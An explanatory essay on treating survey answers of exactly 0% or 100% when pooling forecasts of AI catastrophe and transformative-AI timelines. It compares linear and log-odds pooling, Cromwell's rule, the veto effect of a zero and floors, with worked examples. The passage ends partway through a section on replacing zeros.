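# How to treat answers of exactly 0% or 100% when collecting and combining forecasts of AI risk

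## Why answers of exactly 0% or 100% cause trouble

Artificial intelligence has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so researchers can't estimate the probability of one from past cases. Instead, they ask AI scientists, experienced forecasters or the public questions such as "How likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" Each person gives a probability, and the researchers usually combine the answers into one figure that journalists and officials can cite. They use the same method for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people give answers like 2% or 30%, but a few answer exactly 0% or 100%, and how researchers treat those few answers can determine the combined figure.

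### Credences, odds and log odds

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it. *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley 1980) describes a way to measure it. The person chooses between two gambles with the same prize. They win the first if the claim turns out true, and the second if a ball picked at random from an urn is white. If they are indifferent between the gambles when 20 of every 100 balls are white, their credence is 20%.

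The test shows how strong a credence of exactly 0% is. Assuming the prize could be collected, a person with that credence in an AI catastrophe would be indifferent between betting on the catastrophe and betting on drawing a white ball from an urn that has none. They would choose a bet on an urn with one white ball in a billion over either of these. Few people who write "0%" on a form have thought about it in those terms. Someone with a credence of 0.3% may well write 0% because the form asks for whole numbers. It therefore helps to distinguish a person's credence from the probability they report. An *extreme answer* is a reported probability of exactly 0% or exactly 100%, whatever the person's credence.

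If a claim has probability p, its *odds* are p/(1 − p), the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity |
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 (1 to 19) | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25 (1 to 4) | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 (3 to 2) | 0.41 |
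| 99% | 99 (99 to 1) | 4.60 |
| 100% | infinite | plus infinity |

A forecast of 0% is one percentage point from 1%, the same distance as between 49% and 50%, but on the log-odds scale it is infinitely far from every other probability. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% reduces its log odds by about 2.3, as does lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01%, and no number of such steps reaches 0%.

### A credence that no evidence can move

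Log odds are more than a mathematical curiosity, because they are the scale on which evidence adds up. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E, is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever E is. If P(H) is 1, H has no chance of being false, so P(E) equals P(E given H), the two cancel, and the result is 1.

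The same rule is easier to follow in odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 0%, and both then learn something that is 100 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The first person's odds go from 1/99 to 100/99, which is a probability of about 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 99%. The other person's odds start at 0, so they are still 0 after being multiplied by 100 twice. In log odds, each piece of evidence adds about 4.6, but a probability of 0% is minus infinity, which stays the same when 4.6 is added.

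No amount of ordinary evidence can move someone from an intermediate probability to 0% or 100%, either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that a person who starts from any finite log odds would need infinitely strong evidence to reach 0 or 1. A respondent who really has a credence of 0% in an AI catastrophe therefore began there, rounded, or reasoned in some way that Bayes' theorem does not describe.

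The ordinary rules of probability allow a credence of zero in something possible. Lindley thought this was a gap in the rules. He called it "unreasonably rigid" to hold out against all evidence, and proposed an extra requirement, which he named Cromwell's rule: if a quantity can take only finitely many values, no value should get probability zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* recounts that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, asking it to "think it possible you may be mistaken". For a yes-or-no event, the rule also excludes 100%, because giving 100% to "yes" means giving 0% to "no".

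Lindley made one exception, for matters that logic settles. Once a calculation has established the millionth digit of π, for example, a person can reasonably assign a probability of exactly 0 to each of the other nine digits.

A person can also be certain of a general theory of how the world works, as well as of a single outcome. In an example of Lindley's, a scientist is sure that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After seeing 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives probability one half to a one in the next place. The scientist's probabilities are consistent with each other, but they never change in response to evidence. Similarly, a respondent may answer 0% about AI because they are certain of a theory on which machines can never be dangerous.

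Lindley also worried that zeros could prevent evidence from resolving disagreements. Two scientists who give different but non-zero probabilities to a hypothesis can look for an experiment whose outcome would favour one of them, and with enough data they will end up close together. If one of them gives zero probability to what the other thinks possible, no experiment can settle their disagreement. This is good advice for respondents, but it is less useful to a researcher who already has a 0% in a spreadsheet, because Cromwell's rule excludes the 0% without specifying a number to replace it.

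### Do some possible events deserve probability zero?

Philosophers have argued over a close relative of Cromwell's rule called Regularity, which says that a rational person gives credence 0 only to what is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces a betting argument for it to John Kemeny and Abner Shimony, who showed in 1955 that anyone who breaks the rule will consider some set of bets fair even though it can lose money and never make any. For instance, someone with a credence of 0% in an AI catastrophe should think it fair to promise a million dollars if one happens, in return for nothing. Whether this is a serious problem is debatable, since the loss is possible but not guaranteed.

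Cases with infinitely many possibilities raise a real objection to Regularity. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who doesn't know a coin's bias spreads their credence evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1, so their credence in any range equals its length. The claim that the coin is *exactly* fair covers only the value 0.5, a range of length 0, so it gets credence 0. Yet the coin might be exactly fair, and the person doesn't seem irrational. The philosopher David Lewis wanted to keep Regularity by giving such claims an infinitesimal credence, larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

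The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014) that infinitesimals bring in far more structure than anyone's credences have, and that the charge of stubbornness fails in these cases anyway. If people can learn infinitely precise facts, such as the exact bias of a coin, then learning a fact that had credence zero can raise another claim's credence above zero. This requires a richer account of conditional probability than the usual ratio. If people cannot learn such facts, it is not stubborn never to believe them.

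Easwaran's argument seems a fair defence of some zeros, but it gives almost no support to an answer of 0% about AI. It concerns cases where any positive probability would be too high, and most of these involve infinite precision. "AI causes human extinction by 2100" is a yes-or-no question, the simplest instance of the finite case for which Lindley proposed the rule, and a sceptic who finds 1% absurdly high can answer one in a million or one in a trillion. The closest equivalent to the coin example in AI forecasting would be the claim that transformative AI arrives at one exact instant, specified to infinitely many decimal places of a second. Giving that claim a probability of zero does no harm, because nobody asks about it. Survey questions cover ranges, such as whether transformative AI arrives by 2040.

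A respondent could also appeal to Lindley's exception for logic by arguing that the question describes something self-contradictory, such as a machine that really thinks. But an argument about the concept of thinking is much less certain than a calculation of π, and Arbital mentions that some people would extend Cromwell's rule even to logical facts.

### From one person's zero to the group's

So far the trouble belongs to one person. It can spread to the whole group when a researcher combines the answers, and whether it does depends on the method. The philosophers Lee Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), a survey of such methods, begin with the one that most people would think of, a plain average. The *linear pool* of n answers p₁, p₂, …, pₙ is their arithmetic mean:

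linear pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

A researcher who trusts some respondents more than others can give each a weight, so long as the weights add up to 1.

The *log-odds pool* is the same kind of average on the other scale. Turn each answer into log odds, take the mean, and turn the result back into a probability:

L = (1/n) × [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))], and log-odds pool = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ).

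Forecasters often call this the geometric mean of odds, while Elkin and Pettigrew call it geometric or logarithmic pooling. Their formula for a yes-or-no event shows where a zero enters the calculation. Let A be the geometric mean of the n probabilities (the nth root of their product), and let B be the geometric mean of their complements (1 − p for each probability p). The pool is then A/(A + B). In their running example, three epidemiologists put the chance that the world eradicates polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. A is about 0.438 and B about 0.458, so the log-odds pool is about 49%. The linear pool is 50%, so the choice of method makes almost no difference with answers like these.

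Suppose that five people give the probability of the same AI catastrophe as 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The linear pool is 86/5, or 17.2%. The log-odds pool is 0%, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, which makes the mean minus infinity too. The other version of the formula gives the same result, because A is a product that includes a zero. The group's figure is therefore 0% because one person answered 0%, even though the other four think that the catastrophe could happen and one of them thinks it more likely than not. If someone adopts this figure as their own credence, Bayes' theorem implies that no later evidence will change it.

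A single answer of 0% makes the log-odds pool 0% however large the group is, even if the other 999 people answer 60%. Giving that answer less weight, even one thousandth, doesn't change the result, because weights act as exponents on the odds and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

Then a sixth person answers 100%. The linear pool rises to 186/6, or 31%. The log-odds pool becomes undefined, because computing it means adding minus infinity to plus infinity. In the formula A/(A + B), A and B are now both zero, which gives zero divided by zero.

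The linear pool at least returns a number every time, but extreme answers still shift it. The 0% lowers the average from 21.5% for the other four answers to 17.2%, a drop of 4.3 percentage points. The 100% adds 13.8 points. When most answers are low, as they often are for catastrophes, a lone 100% moves an average of probabilities much more than a lone 0% does. The difference between 0% and a very small number barely affects the linear pool. If the 0% were one in a million instead, the result would still be 17.2% to four decimal places.

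### "Never" and "certainly by 2050"

The same problem is easier to miss in surveys about timelines (when some kind of AI will arrive). A researcher may ask for the probability that transformative AI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100, or for the year by which the respondent thinks it 50% likely. A respondent who answers "never" is giving 0% for every date, and one who is sure it will arrive by 2050 is giving 100% for 2050 and every later date.

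If those two respondents are in the same group, with everyone else somewhere in between, the log-odds pool is 0% before 2050 and undefined from then on. The linear pool gives a sensible-looking curve, but with one "never" among five respondents it cannot rise above 80%, however distant the date. A researcher who collects years instead of probabilities cannot average the answers until somebody decides what to substitute for "never".

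### Four views

There are four main approaches. The first is to average the probabilities directly, counting a 0% as 0%. The second is to replace every 0% with a small positive number, the *floor*, and every 100% with a matching ceiling, then average the log odds. The third is to take the median, or to drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging. The fourth is to change the question so that fewer people answer 0% or 100%.

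People who disagree about how to treat answers of exactly 0% or 100% usually disagree about more basic questions. One is whether people who answer 0% know something the others don't or have mostly rounded down, and whether they would still answer 0% if the form let them write 0.01%. Others are whether a group's figure should change much when one member moves from one in a hundred to one in a million, and whether anyone can choose a floor (the lowest probability allowed) without in effect choosing the result.

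## The view that probabilities should be averaged directly

The simplest of the four approaches is to average the answers as they stand, so nobody has to choose a floor. Its defenders think a zero is one person's opinion and should lower the group's figure without determining it.

### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

The philosopher Toby Ord defends the linear pool with an example in which someone chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. One expert puts p at 10%, and a more doubtful expert puts it at 0.1%. The table shows the gamble's expected value under each pool and how it changes as the doubtful expert's estimate falls.

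| Doubtful expert's estimate | Linear pool | Gamble's expected value | Log-odds pool | Gamble's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 25.25 | 1.04% | 5.2 |
| One in a billion | 5.00% | 25.00 | 0.001% | 0.005 |
| 0% | 5% | 25 | 0% | 0 |

Someone who uses the linear pool takes the gamble in every row, while someone who uses the log-odds pool always takes the sure 10. With the one-in-a-billion estimate, the log-odds user would still take the sure 10 if the prize were 500,000. Ord finds this crazy, because one of the two experts sees a 10% chance of winning. If the doubtful expert says 0%, no prize is large enough to make the log-odds user take the gamble.

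The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose a government could spend 10 on a safeguard that would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe costing 500, and its two advisers put the chance of that catastrophe at 10% and 0%. The linear pool gives a 5% chance, so the safeguard would save 25 on average and is worth buying. The log-odds pool gives a 0% chance, so the expected saving is zero however much the catastrophe would cost.

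The linear pool works well here because expected value is proportional to probability. In the table's top row, one expert values the gamble at 50 and the other at 0.5, and the linear pool gives the average of those valuations, 25.25. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, makes the general point that if the members of a group want the same things and the group uses a linear pool, it will never prefer an option that every member thinks is worse.

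### If one expert is right

Behind Ord's example is a particular picture of disagreement, which he calls a mixture model. One of the experts has the right probability, and we don't know which. If each is equally likely to be right, the ordinary rules of probability give

P(win) = ½ × 10% + ½ × 0.1% = 5.05%.

Let pᵢ be the answer of respondent i, out of n respondents, and let wᵢ be our credence that respondent i is the one who is right. Our probability is then the weighted linear pool w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. A respondent who answers 0% adds nothing to this sum but still takes up a share of the weight. In the previous section's example, the answers were 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the pooled probability is 17.2%.

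Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who generally prefers to average log odds, agrees that the linear pool is exactly right in one case, when you think only one of the estimates is correct but don't know which. Usually, he says, every estimate is some evidence about the answer. He put the chance that forecasters would end up simply preferring the linear pool at below 1%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for averaging more strongly and sets out the assumption in more detail. It assumes that one expert's probabilities are well calibrated (events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time) and use all the available information, that the other experts add nothing useful, and that you have no idea who the good expert is, even after seeing the numbers. The last condition is hard to meet when one of the numbers is zero. Anyone who accepts Cromwell's rule already thinks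 0% can't be the right credence in an AI catastrophe, so they have a reason to trust that respondent less than the others.

### Probabilities that add up

A more technical argument in the essay is that the log-odds pool can give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose three experts forecast whether transformative AI will arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2100, or after 2100, if ever. Each expert gives 50% to a different possibility and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives each possibility one third. The log-odds pool gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, even though one of them has to happen.

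A reader of the essay suggested scaling the figures up so that they sum to 100%. The author replied that the probability of "before 2040" would then depend on which other periods the researcher asked about. It would be 32.5% if the researcher asked only about that period and 33.3% if the researcher asked about all three, even though the experts' beliefs were the same.

Answers of 0% make the problem much worse. If three experts each rule out a different one of three possibilities and split their credence evenly between the other two, the log-odds pool gives all three possibilities 0%, and no rescaling can make them sum to 100%. The linear pool gives each possibility one third.

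The essay also considers how much one unreliable respondent can distort the combined forecast. In a survey of 1,000 people, a respondent who switches from 0% to 100% moves the linear pool by a tenth of a percentage point, which is the most any one person can move it. When log-odds are averaged instead, one person's effect has no limit.

The essay offers a counterexample to a common argument from supporters of log odds, that an extreme number deserves extra influence because nobody would give one without strong evidence. Two experts predict the exact sequence that 20 tosses of a certain coin will produce. One thinks the coin is fair and so gives every sequence a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is the one claiming special knowledge, even though 10% looks more moderate, because anybody who knew nothing about the coin would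 say one in a million. Some forecasts of 0% for AI catastrophe may also reflect a lack of knowledge, if they come from people who have never heard of a specific way that one could happen.

### When new evidence arrives

Supporters of the log-odds pool also like its *external Bayesianity*, which means that the result is the same whether a group pools its credences before or after updating on shared evidence. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the property is undesirable, because evidence about the world is also evidence about which forecasters to trust.

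Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the same objection with a horse race. Daniel thinks it very likely that Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar did win. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so he should have more weight when the group pools their forecasts for today's race. Howard Raiffa published a theorem in 1968 showing that the linear pool agrees with Bayes' theorem if each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

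An average of probabilities can still respond correctly to evidence when one respondent answers 0%, provided that the respondents are reweighted by how much probability they gave that evidence. Suppose that one respondent gives an AI catastrophe 0%, another gives it 10%, and we trust them equally, so the average is 5%. Both then see a warning sign that has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. The first respondent stays at 0%, while the second rises to about 92%. But the first had given the warning sign only a 0.5% chance of appearing, against 5.45% from the second, so the first respondent's weight falls from 50% to about 8%. The weighted average rises to 84%, which is what Bayes' theorem gives for someone who starts at 5%. A researcher who repeated the survey and kept the weights equal would get 46%, however, and in practice researchers rarely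 reweight respondents this way.

### An argument from accuracy

Pettigrew's main argument for linear pooling is about accuracy. He measures accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which people always expect their own probabilities to score best. By a theorem he relies on, if a group's credences are not a linear pool of its members' credences, there is a linear pool that *every* member expects to be more accurate. If they are a linear pool, there is no alternative that every member expects to be at least as accurate. In the example of the three periods, all three experts expect 33.3% to score slightly better than 32.5%. It would be odd for a group to hold credences that all its members want to exchange for the same alternative.

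The argument gives a good reason to use a linear pool, but it doesn't show that the answer should be 17.2%. Pettigrew leaves open how to set the initial weights, and on a single yes-or-no question, a linear pool can produce any figure from the lowest answer to the highest, depending on the weights. It can even produce the log-odds pool's 0% for the five answers, by giving all the weight to the person who said 0%. A defender of 17.2% therefore needs a separate reason to weight people equally.

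### What a zero does to an average

In a linear pool, a zero can only dilute the other answers. If one of n people says 0%, the pool is the average of everyone else's answers multiplied by (n − 1)/n. For the five answers, that factor is 4/5, so the zero lowered the average from 21.5% to 17.2%. In a group of 200, one zero would lower the average by only 1/200 of its value.

The disadvantage is that no number of zeros can fully cancel one high answer. If one of n people answers h, the average is at least h/n. The 60% in the example guarantees an average of at least 12%, even if the other four people are well informed and all say 0%.

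A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrated this with a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. The discussion also included a case with the same numbers in which the outlier is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

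Linear pools also lose most of the information in a well-informed sceptic's forecast. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommends the log-odds pool as a default, imagines an outsider who gives an event 10% and an insider with private information who gives it 1 in 1,000. The linear pool is 5.05%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead, the linear pool falls only to 5.005%, while the log-odds pool falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The essay argues that the example is unfair, because anyone who *knows* that one expert is better informed should give that expert more weight under either method. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with an anonymous survey, where nobody can tell which respondent is the insider.

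How serious this dilution is depends on why people give tiny probabilities. One forecaster objected to Ord that competent people would almost never disagree by a factor of billions unless one of them effectively knew the outcome, in which case the tiny number deserves a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientists often calculate a probability such as 10⁻¹² from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. If forecasts of 0% for AI risk come from models in this way, it makes sense to dilute them.

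### Calibrated people, uncalibrated average

The statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the best-known mathematical result against the linear pool in *Combining probability forecasts*. If two or more forecasters are each calibrated and don't always agree, any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is not calibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too far from 0% and 100%.

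Averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters can produce an underconfident forecast. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the events in a long list will happen. One forecaster always knows the outcome and answers 0% or 100%, while another knows nothing and always answers 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 75% for every event that happens and 25% for every event that doesn't.

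The general proof is short. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let p and q be the two forecasts and z their average. If p is calibrated, then over many events the average of Y × p equals the average of p², and the same goes for q and for z. But if p and q are both calibrated,

average of Y × z = ½ × (average of p² + average of q²),

average of z² = ½ × (average of p² + average of q²) − ¼ × average of (p − q)².

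The two lines are equal only if p and q never differ. Otherwise the average of z² is too small, so when the pooled forecast is high, events tend to happen more often than it implies, and when it is low, they tend to happen less often.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the linear pool through an adjustable curve that pushes it towards 0% or 100%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, covers several studies in which versions of this method beat the plain linear pool. Kinney (2021), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, similarly replies to Pettigrew that people who care only about accuracy can do better with stacking, a machine-learning technique that uses past data to work out how to combine forecasts. Both remedies need a record of forecasts and outcomes, and there are no past AI catastrophes to fit them to.

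The theorem also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, which makes it a weaker objection to averaging AI survey answers than it first appears. If the people who answer 0% or 100% are overconfident, averaging may correct some of their error by pulling their answers towards the middle, although nobody can check this directly for forecasts of human extinction.

### What the pooled number is for

Sevilla eventually accepted the linear pool for forecasts that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, someone might forecast transformative AI first on the assumption that it will grow out of today's language models, and then on the assumption that it will come from simulated human brains. The right way to combine these forecasts is to weight each by the probability of its assumption and add them up. A 0% forecast under one assumption is harmless here, because it doesn't rule out transformative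 AI under the other. For all-things-considered judgments, where each person has already weighed the rival assumptions, Sevilla still preferred log odds, though he admitted that his argument for this was poor.

Survey respondents who answer "0%" rarely say whether they mean "0% if my theory of how AI works is right" or "0%, even after allowing for the chance that my theory is wrong". The linear pool suits the first meaning much better.

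Ord himself doesn't think averaging probabilities is always best. In another of his examples, two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. The linear pool implies a lifespan of about 20 years and the log-odds pool about 100. Ord would instead average the experts' expected lifespans, 10 years and 1,000 years, to get 505. Under the mixture reading, then, you should average whatever the decision depends on, which may not be the probability. This can bring back the problem with zeros. An expert who puts the yearly risk at 0% expects the institution to last forever, which makes the average lifespan infinite whatever the other expert thinks, just as a single "never" does to an average of arrival years.

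Sevilla objected that a group should settle on one best probability and then use it for every decision. Ord came to think the ideal method would keep the whole spread of answers and reduce them to a single number only when a decision required it.

Pettigrew draws a different distinction, between a summary of what a group's members think and a summary of what they know collectively. Suppose two historians working in separate archives have each found one of two documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other has found anything, so both give the theory a low probability. A low figure is a correct summary of their opinions but a badly wrong summary of what they know collectively. Pettigrew defends linear pooling only for summaries of opinion. A journalist reporting what AI researchers believe wants a summary of opinion, but a government deciding how much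 to spend on prevention probably wants a summary of what the researchers know collectively.

### Three cards

Another of Ord's examples counts against every method that uses only the forecasters' probabilities. A dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King and gives one card each to Alice, Bob and Carol. The highest card wins. Alice and Bob look at their own cards and privately write down the chance that Carol will win. Both write 50%. Either of them would have written 0% if they held the King, so Carol must have it and her chance of winning is 100%. The linear pool, the log-odds pool and the median all give 50%.

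If Alice and Bob had instead written 50% for the toss of a fair coin, 50% would have been correct. The correct answer is 100% in the card game and 50% for the coin, even though the list of answers is the same, so no rule that uses only the list can be right in both cases. Sevilla thought the card game unusual, because the two answers are so much more informative together than alone. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* also gives a more ordinary example, in which two experts start from the same probability, collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence supports 10% if they started at 50%, and 50% if they started at 10%.

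When Alice does hold the King in the card game, she writes 0% and Bob writes 50%. Alice's answer is correct, and the log-odds pool also gives Carol a 0% chance of winning, but the linear pool gives her 25% even though she has already lost. If a survey collects only probabilities, analysts can't tell whether a respondent who answered 0% knows the outcome, as Alice does, or rounded down from 0.3%.

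## The view that log odds should be averaged after the extremes are bounded

People who prefer the log-odds pool tend to think that someone who says 1 in 10,000 has probably seen evidence that the rest of the group lacks, so the answer should pull the group's figure down a long way. To keep a 0% from pulling it all the way to zero, they replace each 0% with a floor and each 100% with a ceiling before averaging. They have to defend both the averaging and the floor, and the averaging is much easier to defend.

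### Pooling before or after the evidence

Linear pools with fixed weights lack external Bayesianity, but the proof that the log-odds pool has it is very short. Suppose two people have odds o₁ and o₂ for an AI catastrophe, and a researcher pools them with equal weights to get odds of √(o₁ × o₂). Both people then learn of a warning sign, and they agree that it is k times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by k, so the new pool is

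√(k × o₁ × k × o₂) = k × √(o₁ × o₂).

The researcher would have got the same result by updating the old pooled figure, because the evidence adds ln k to the log odds of each answer and so adds ln k to their average.

If two people answer 1% and 20%, and a warning sign then multiplies the odds by 10 (k = 10), the log-odds pool rises from 4.8% to 33% whether pooling or updating comes first. The linear pool starts at 10.5% and rises to 54% when updated. Updating the two answers first gives 9.2% and 71%, which average to 40%. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the log-odds pool with weights that add up to 1 is the only formula for which the order never matters.

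This makes the group behave like a single person who follows Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't show that the group's figure is a good one. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets the pool as an average of the experts' evidence, and an average is smaller than a sum. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in which you and a colleague start with the same opinion about a coin's bias. You then see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and your colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling your credences about the bias geometrically gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength, because you end up where one person would after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, although the two of you have seen 200 tosses.

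Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when averaging log odds gives exactly the right probability. One such case is when two people report the same evidence. If their evidence is independent and they started from the same probability, the correct method is to add it, which gives a more extreme figure than averaging. Respondents to AI risk surveys have probably read many of the same arguments, so averaging seems more accurate than adding, but nobody has measured how much their evidence overlaps.

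### What an informed low answer does

In Sevilla's example of the outsider and the insider, the insider has half the weight, so when log odds are averaged, each tenfold drop in the insider's odds divides the pooled odds by √10, or about 3.2. In the linear pool, once the insider says 1 in 1,000, any lower answer reduces the pooled probability by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Whether that sensitivity is good depends on how much differences between very small probabilities matter. Eric Neyman, a computer scientist who co-wrote *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), connects this question to how people score forecasts. The *log score* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Repeating the answer of a randomly chosen expert gives an average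 log score of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. The log-odds pool, 25%, scores 1.386 or 0.288. That is better by 0.11 in both cases, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under squared error (the *Brier score*), the linear pool, 30%, gives the best guarantee.

Neyman advises using the same judgment to choose both the scoring rule and the pooling method. Someone who thinks 0.01% is importantly different from 1% has a reason to use the log score and to pool log odds, while someone who would round both to zero may as well use the linear pool.

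However, the argument fails when an expert answers exactly 0%. If the event happens, picking an expert at random has an infinitely bad expected log score, so every positive answer is an infinite improvement. The guarantee then depends only on the case where the event doesn't happen, where a smaller answer always scores better. By this argument, the answer should be as close to zero as possible without reaching it, which doesn't help anyone choose a floor.

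### A test on Metaculus questions

An analyst who writes under the name Simon M compared the methods on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. Half the questions had at least 78 forecasters.

| Method | Log score | Brier score | Log score with recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 0.409 | 0.130 | 0.370 |
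| Median | 0.417 | 0.134 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.438 | 0.138 | 0.392 |

The log-odds pool scored best of the three on every measure, but not by much. Giving 66.4% to the correct outcome every time would produce a log score of 0.409, and giving it 64.5% would produce 0.438. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than switching methods, and a linear pool with that weighting beat a log-odds pool without it.

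Part of the advantage may be specific to the Metaculus data. Forecasters were underconfident in the site's early years, and the log-odds pool usually lies further from 50% than the linear pool, so it would have corrected some of that underconfidence by accident.

Simon M's script used a grid of probabilities from 1% to 99%, so no forecast in the test was 0% or 100%. This is the test's main limitation as evidence on how to treat extreme answers. The test in effect pooled log odds with a floor of 1% and a ceiling of 99%, and it supports averaging log odds within that range. It can't show whether 1% is a better floor than one in a million, because the script used no other floor.

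Results with AI forecasters are less favourable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines several runs of an AI system on each question, found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It did find that averaging log odds was less affected by crashed runs, for which the software entered 50%, or log odds of 0. If four runs give 95% and a fifth crashes, the linear pool falls by about nine percentage points and the log-odds pool by only about four. If the software entered 0% instead, the log-odds pool would fall to 0% unless the extremes were bounded first.

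### The veto

A single answer of 0%, with any positive weight, makes the log-odds pool 0% unless someone else answers 100%. Likewise, a single answer of 100% makes the pool 100% unless someone else answers 0%. Statisticians call this a *veto*.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a neural network as a group of smaller agents and favors logarithmic pooling partly because each member can block an outcome it finds intolerable by assigning that outcome 0%. That makes sense for a committee whose members have blocking rights, but a survey respondent who writes 0% is giving an opinion about what will happen.

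Philosophers usually limit the rule to people who share some possibilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg define the geometric pool only for people with *overlapping support*, meaning that at least one possibility gets a positive probability from both. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart 2023) imposes the same condition on larger groups. On a yes-or-no question, this excludes only groups that contain both a 0% and a 100%, for which the formula would divide by zero. It does nothing about extreme answers in other groups. If one person answers 0% and four answer 60%, all five think that "no" is possible, so they satisfy the condition and the veto applies in full.

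Software has to return some number when a group's answers include both 0% and 100%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 70 AI forecasters, uses 50% in that case, and 0% if there is a zero but no 100%. Tammet and colleagues point out that returning 50% is a convention, because the rule gives zero divided by zero. The convention also has a drastic effect, since adding a respondent who says 100% to the five answers in the running example (0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%) would raise the group's figure from 0% to 50%.

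Baccelli and Stewart nevertheless defend the veto in a setting where zeros come from real knowledge. Everyone starts with the same nonzero probabilities, then each person learns something true and updates on it. Geometric pooling then gives the same result as updating on everyone's information at once, provided people report a probability for every detailed possibility. Linear pooling can't do this except in trivial cases.

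In Ord's card game, Alice holds the Jack, Bob holds the Queen and Carol holds the King. Suppose Alice and Bob report a probability for each of the six possible deals, instead of only Carol's chance of winning. Alice gives 0% to the four deals in which she doesn't hold the Jack, and Bob gives 0% to the four in which he doesn't hold the Queen. Only one deal has a nonzero probability from both of them, and in that deal Carol has the King. The geometric pool therefore gives her a 100% chance of winning, which is correct, while the linear pool still gives 50%.

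So a veto is right when the person using it has seen the card. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that this result is less useful than it looks, because people who report that much detail have in effect told you their evidence, and you could simply update on it. A respondent who gives AI extinction 0% has no comparable observation that rules it out, and the survey collects only one probability from each respondent.

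### Ways to replace a zero

The most common fix is to replace extreme answers with fixed limits. *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 2,300 people on 166 geopolitical questions. Every question had received both a 0% and a 100%, so at least one person per question had been certain of something false. The researchers changed these answers to 1% and 99%, and Froolow later made the same substitution for 0% answers about AI risk. Dan Ariely's team had used 2% and 98% in 2000. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) used a much lower floor of 0.01%, because the log score of a 0% forecast is infinite if the event happens.

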